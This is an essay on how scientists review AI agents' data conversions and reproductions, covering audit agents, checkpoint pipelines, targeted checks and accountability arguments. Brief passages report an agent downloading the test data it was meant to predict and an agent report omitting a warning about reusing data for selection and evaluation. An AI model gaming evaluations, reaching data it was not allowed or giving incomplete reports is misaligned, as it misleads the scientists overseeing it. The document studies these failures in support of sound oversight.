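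A separate test without human reviewers suggests that the records make false claims much easier to detect. The researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report and falsified 25. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

How the records are organised also seems to matter. The same model did worse on records from two other systems. In one case, a report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the records but scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

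One reviewer challenged a statistical error reported by the audit agent, pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. Another session revealed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict. The researchers went back to an earlier saved version, blocked the download and continued from there.

These experiments tested whether a report matches the work, so they don't show that an audit agent would catch a misunderstanding that affects all of the work, such as the reversed choice labels. But a scientist could ask the agent where the meaning of −1 was confirmed, and it would be useful to learn that it never was.

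### What the reviewer's time costs

Review is worthwhile if it takes less time than the agent saves, but few of the studies measure both. Klest estimates that agents cut about two years of particle physics work to a month, even with constant supervision, but this estimate comes from one scientist's experience.

Brodeur and colleagues found that teams without AI took 82 minutes on average to rerun a study's code. With about 2.8 members per team, that could amount to nearly four person-hours. They also cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. Searching for errors takes longer than rerunning code, and their teams missed most errors even with the rest of the day available.

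The DiscoveryAgent test allows a rough estimate of reviewer time per error found. At an hour per person, reviewers with the audit agent spent about 17 minutes for each planted error they found, while those without it spent a combined four hours and found only one.

A scientist would need *H* hours to do a whole data conversion by hand. With an agent, the scientist spends *S* hours setting up the task, *R* hours reviewing the result and *F* hours fixing errors, so the agent saves *H* − (*S* + *R* + *F*) hours.

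Setup might take an hour and review about two, at five minutes per decision. If the reviewer finds two errors and spends half an hour on each, the total is about four hours. That saves a lot of time if the conversion would otherwise have taken a week, but none if it would have taken an afternoon.

A reviewer new to the dataset would probably need more than five minutes per decision. To notice that the agent kept the wrong neurons, the reviewer has to know which ones belong, and learning that is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Zhang and Branson could grade decisions quickly because they had already converted every dataset themselves.

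False alarms add to reviewers' work. If a checker's precision is *p*, a person has to examine 1/*p* flags on average for each real error. The Codex judge without a reference had a precision of 28%, which means 3.6 flags per real error. Checkers that look for objective mistakes in published papers do much better. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). This works out to 1.2 flags per real mistake, although the checker ignored matters of judgement.

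Even a low rate of false alarms can keep experts busy when AI checks papers cheaply. In the blog post *ai checks papers for errors*, lennxa quotes figures for the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for errors in published papers. Analysing a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars, and about 10% of the alleged errors are false. An expert in the subject has to check each alleged error, and the project's founder, Steve Newman, calls finding those experts its greatest bottleneck.

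Review also takes more time per error caught as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer reads all 26 decisions in 130 minutes and catches 60% of the errors. At the first round's fault rate of 12.9%, the reviewer would catch about two errors per run, or one every 65 minutes. If agents got 99% of decisions right, the same reviewer would catch about one error every six runs, or one every 14 hours or so of review. The reviewer would also find it harder to stay attentive through five clean conversions in a row.

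## How to divide the work between agent and scientist

There are several workable arrangements between checking every decision and checking none, and a scientist can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the scientist does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoints | Approves the plan, then the work at agreed points | The agent's code can depart from what the scientist approved |
| Targeted review | Checks the steps where agents tend to go wrong | Errors elsewhere get through |
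| Flagged decisions | Reads only what an agent judge flags | Without a reference solution, the better judge in the mouse benchmark missed 44% of the errors |
| Spot checks | Reviews a few conversions from a large batch in full | The rest of the batch stays uncorrected |

### Checkpoints in SHARP

SHARP is a system for reproducing published analyses with fixed checkpoints, which Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline*. It runs on Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the work goes as follows:

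1. The scientist names the paper and the results to reproduce. The agent reads the paper and asks questions about anything unclear.
2. The agent proposes a plan, with ten tasks by default, and marks some of them as checkpoints. The scientist can change the tasks or move the checkpoints, and has to approve the plan before any work starts.
3. The agent does one task at a time. It delegates parts of the task to more specialised agents, which extract details from the paper, write code and tests, handle the statistics or criticise the result.
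4. The agent decides from the tests and the plan whether the task is complete. If the task isn't a checkpoint, it goes on to the next.
5. At a checkpoint, the agent stops, summarises its work, and explains how to run the code and where to look for problems. The scientist can try the code and ask questions, then approves the work or requests changes.

The last step has a weakness, because the scientist starts from the agent's own account of where problems are likely. An agent that has misunderstood the paper will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

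Birk and colleagues tried SHARP on one analysis from particle physics. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a published model, ParticleNet-Lite, identifies the jets that come from top quarks. The agent had to prepare the data, rebuild the model, train it nine times and estimate the uncertainties. The table shows the three runs. "Ordinary jets per false alarm" is the number of jets not from top quarks that the model classifies for each one it mistakes for a top-quark jet.

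| | Published | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary jets per false alarm, when the model finds 50% of top-quark jets | 325 | 318 | 317 | 323 |
| Ordinary jets per false alarm, when it finds 30% | 1,262 | 1,278 | 1,188 | 1,147 |
| Messages from the scientist | – | 9 | 24 | 31 |
| Messages needed to stay faithful to the paper | – | 3 | 10 | 15 |

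The results are close to the published ones, except on the 30% measure, which is especially sensitive to small differences. Each run took about a working day, during which the scientist supervised two runs at once and did other work in between. The amount of help varied a lot. In the third run, the scientist sent 14 messages after the opening prompt that the agent needed in order to follow the paper, compared with two in the first. (A small AI model classified the messages, so these counts are approximate.)

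Birk and colleagues didn't try a run without a person, so it isn't clear how much the checkpoints contributed. The best evidence for them comes from a mistake during development. The dataset includes an extra particle that reveals the right answer, so a model that is given it doesn't need to learn the task. The agent loaded that particle, and the automated tests didn't detect the mistake. This didn't happen in the three reported runs, but Gregor Kasieczka, one of SHARP's creators, had also helped create the dataset, and few scientists who reuse data will know its pitfalls that well.

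### How far reproduction is translation

Birk and colleagues argue that agents suit reproduction because the paper already specifies the analysis, so the agent only has to translate the text into code and doesn't need to extrapolate.

They say a paper is "ideally" a complete specification, but many papers fall short. The paper in the immigration study, for example, left out choices that affected the results. SHARP's agent could also read public code related to the ParticleNet paper and occasionally did, so its success doesn't show that the paper alone was enough. The agent still got some details wrong, such as how the learning rate changes during training. Scientists usually caught these errors by repeatedly asking it to check its code against the paper.

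Converting data is only partly translation. Working out what +1 means in the IBL data is a translation problem, because the consortium's library contains the answer. But the sources can't settle which neurons to keep for a new study, because the original scientists never considered that study. Checkpoints are probably most useful at decisions like this. An agent could also stop and ask whenever it reaches one, but it would have to recognise that the sources don't answer the question. The Codex runs that discarded most of the Zhong neurons apparently took the paper's filters as the answer.

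### Reviewing the steps most likely to go wrong

Zhang and Branson recommend a targeted review without providing a checklist, but their examples suggest four checks. Claude Code's third run on the IBL data, one of their examples of a faulty conversion, shows how these checks would work.

The reviewer starts by comparing the dataset's counts with the paper's, which could take just a few minutes. The dataset from this run contains data from 135 mice, 438 sessions and about 596,000 neurons. The consortium's paper describes 139 mice and 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed the strict quality tests. The dataset's neuron count is close to the unfiltered total, so the agent almost certainly skipped the quality filter.

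Comparing counts is a good first check but can't be the only one. If a gap of more than 10% from the reference solution triggers a warning, checking the numbers of mice, sessions, trials and neurons would have flagged 26 of the 48 first-round runs. (This leaves out tr  ials in the Majnik data, because the experiment had none and everyone had to invent them.) The other 22 include both runs with stretched movement data. A paper's counts would also be a less exact guide than a reference solution.

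Next, the reviewer traces each variable to its definition. For each of the four variables to predict in the IBL conversion, the reviewer can ask the agent for the file and line that define its values. In this run, the comment that a choice of −1 meant left was only the agent's assumption, and the library's code defines it the opposite way. Wheel speed and motion energy don't distinguish left from right, but the side on which the mouse expected the stimulus could be reversed in the same way.

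This step is easier if the agent links to its sources as it works. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of agents that help scientists analyse complex data, participants followed such links to check whether the sources supported the agent's recommendations. They were willing to rely on an agent that cited sources, explained its steps and left room to intervene. Scientists may be willing to rely on an agent that is wrong, but a missing citation would have been a useful warning here.

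The reviewer then goes through a list of the exclusions, with the numbers of neurons, trials and sessions before and after each filter. The list should also include any filter in the original code that the agent didn't apply, because the fault in this run was a missing filter. For each filter, the reviewer asks whether the original scientists used it to remove bad recordings or only data that one analysis didn't need.

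Finally, the reviewer checks time alignment by plotting a few trials from the original files next to their converted versions. The benchmark's long prompt already included an instruction to plot every processing step for up to two sessions, but the choice of session matters. For the Majnik data, the reviewer should pick a session with dropped camera frames and check the alignment just after the missing frames.

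| Check | Errors from the benchmark that it should expose |
|---|---|
| Compare counts with the paper | Most neurons missing (Zhong), too few time steps (Allen) |
| Trace each variable to its source | Reversed choices (IBL), instructed side used as the licked side (Hasnain), files treated as sessions (Allen) |
| Inspect exclusions | Unsuitable filters (Zhong), a missing quality filter (IBL) |
| Compare raw examples | Stretched movement data (Majnik), uncleaned tongue positions (Chen) |

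The table may overstate how well the checks work, because they were derived from the same errors they are meant to catch. Nobody has measured how many errors a reviewer would find in a new dataset using these checks, or how long it would take. The list also needs updating, since agents' behavior changed when new models came out. The error in the Allen sessions showed that the reviewer has to read the code as well as the agent's notes.

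### What the people who release data can do

Zhang and Branson's four suggestions for laboratories that share data could prevent many of these errors at the source, but no one has directly tested any of them on data conversion.

| Advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Release working code that loads, processes and analyses the data | All eight benchmark datasets came with code, so there was nothing to compare. Code helped enormously in the immigration study, but the task there was to reproduce a result |
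| Use clear variable names, or explain unclear ones beside the data | Inferred from fields that agents misread, such as R and L |
| Include the processed variables that most users will need | Inferred from processing errors, such as the stretched movement data |
| State the expected counts and other checks | Untested. The long prompt already told agents to match the paper's statistics, and many runs still didn't |

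Zhang and Branson tested changes on the user's side, such as newer models and different prompts, rather than changes to the released data.

Clear names are probably the best place for a small laboratory to start, because choosing them takes almost no effort when someone first creates the file. Their effect would also be easy to test by renaming the two misleading fields in the Hasnain data and repeating the six runs, which would take about six hours of computing time.

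Expected counts help people as well as agents. If the Allen Institute's files had included the maximum number of simultaneous recordings per session (eight) and the number of sessions per mouse, a reviewer could have caught the grouping error without reading any code.

### Why keep a person in charge

The practical reason for human review is that the automatic checks tested so far have missed silent errors. That reason will weaken as agents and checkers improve. Some scientists and philosophers give other reasons, which depend less on how good the agents are.

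Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent can't be an author because it can't take moral responsibility for what it does, so the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the research after publication. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct for reckless behaviour, and Resnik and colleagues think that using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output would qualify. They admit that such a case would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

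Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that a senior scientist doesn't usually take the full blame for a student's misconduct. They reply that when an agent fabricates data, there is no one but the scientist to hold responsible. They also address the complaint that oversight defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, arguing that scientists shouldn't sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency.

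This is a good argument for having a named person answer for every converted dataset, but it doesn't settle how much that person must read. Resnik and colleagues compare agents to tools such as electron microscopes, but also advise scientists to treat agents like graduate students who will make some mistakes. A scientist can answer for a microscope's images without inspecting its electronics, because other people have tested the instrument. Agents that convert data don't yet have a comparable track record. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier so that scientists can track its errors across publications, which would help build one. They also accept that some kinds of work, such as carbon dating, might become highly automated.

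Making scientists formally responsible for an agent's work doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention to it either. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that as agents get better at research, scientists may pay less attention to what they do, much as people have become complacent in self-driving cars. A scientist who signs off without checking is still accountable for the data but has done nothing to improve it.

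The other reason is that scientists gain understanding from doing the work. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, Ai2, which develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted agents to take over time-consuming tasks, such as processing large datasets and writing code. But an early-career biologist deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they planned to teach future students, and another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing.

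The interviewees also wanted to know how an agent had reached its answer, including whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had accessed. Access matters for patient records because even a correct conversion can be unacceptable if the agent opened files it had no permission to use.

According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), Ai2 called the study exploratory, and the interviews showed no single boundary between acceptable and unacceptable uses. The value of doing a task oneself depended on the person. Automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it by hand. For data conversion, this suggests that students should convert at least one dataset themselves, which would also make them better reviewers.

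*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Mohseni, 2026) addresses the concern with a test meant to hold even if AI outperforms people. Scientists may delegate a task if their community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. People must also continue to decide which questions matter and what findings mean. Most of a data conversion could pass this test if the agent leaves a clear record and enough scientists can still read it. It is less clear that delegating the decision about which neurons count as evidence would pass.

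Hogg (2026) takes a harder position in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, arguing that using agents removes human interpretation of results and will lead to substantial distrust in the literature. This objection applies less to data conversion, because a person can still interpret the result. However, labels flipped during conversion would mislead even a careful interpreter.

Birk and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect SHARP to deepen scientists' understanding because it lets them evaluate the analysis instead of writing code. They measured the results, the code and the conversation, but not what the scientist learned.

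### The case for less review

People make mistakes too. Both the 103 teams and the evaluators in the mouse benchmark missed many errors, so a conversion can still contain errors after review. Nobody knows how often scientists make mistakes when they convert data by hand.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after only about a third of their requests, although they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.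 They may have checked other answers outside the chat, but many probably went unchecked.

Some projects are too large for anyone to review in full. *No. 032*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), summarises a preprint in which thousands of agents each analysed one part of an atlas of gene activity in the brain. They finished in minutes work that would take people months, by the preprint's estimate. If there were 2,000 agents, reviewing each one's work for five minutes would take about 167 hours. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the many agents' interpretations to a single agent's, but a preferred interpretation can still be wrong.

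The strongest case for unreviewed conversion is that the data would often not be converted otherwise. For example, nobody had reused most of the datasets at CRCNS, and an agent's imperfect conversion of one could help someone decide whether the data are worth a closer look.

However, review may be more practical than it seems if people share it. One person could review conversions of all 800 or so datasets on DANDI in about a working year if each took two hours, and eight people could do it in the same time if each took two days. Later users would all benefit, at least from the parts of the review that don't depend on their particular study, such as what each field means. The difficulty would be finding reviewers who know enough about each experiment.

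### When an unreviewed result is good enough

Whether to review a result depends on what an error would cost and how likely someone is to notice it in time. Suppose that

- *p* is the chance that a conversion contains an error that matters,
- *r* is the share of such errors that a review would catch,
- *u* is the share that would otherwise go unnoticed until they did damage,
- *C* is the cost of that damage, in hours of work, and
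- *R* is the time the review takes.

Review is then worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *u* × *C* is greater than *R*.

For example, suppose half of all conversions contain an error that matters, and a two-hour review catches 60% of them. If none of the errors would be found otherwise, review saves time on average when an error would waste more than about seven hours (2 ÷ 0.3). If four out of five would show up in the first plot anyway, the threshold rises to about 33 hours. A quick look at some data may not justify the review, but a paper that takes months almost certainly does. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as patients. Including it should lower the threshold a great deal.

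The table applies this reasoning to some typical uses. The last column is a judgement, as no study has compared these levels of review.

| Use | Cost of an error | Chance of noticing it | Reasonable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An introductory notebook | Low | High, because readers run the code | None in advance |
| A rerun of published code | Moderate | High, if the agent hasn't seen the published result | Compare the results |
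| Labels for searching an archive | Low for each record | Low, because a missing record is invisible | Spot checks |
| Converted data for a pilot analysis | Some wasted work | Uncertain | Compare counts and trace the main variables |
| Converted data for a published claim about left and right | A false finding | Very low | All four checks, including the code |
| Patient records for comparing treatments | Possible harm to patients | Low, if the result is plausible | All four checks and an independent reanalysis |

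The use of a dataset can change after the agent converts it. A scientist might convert a dataset for a quick look and then decide to publish the result, or pass the file to a colleague who assumes that someone has checked it. An unreviewed dataset should therefore come with the agent's code and a note that no one has reviewed it, so that the next user can review the conversion if errors would matter more in the new use.
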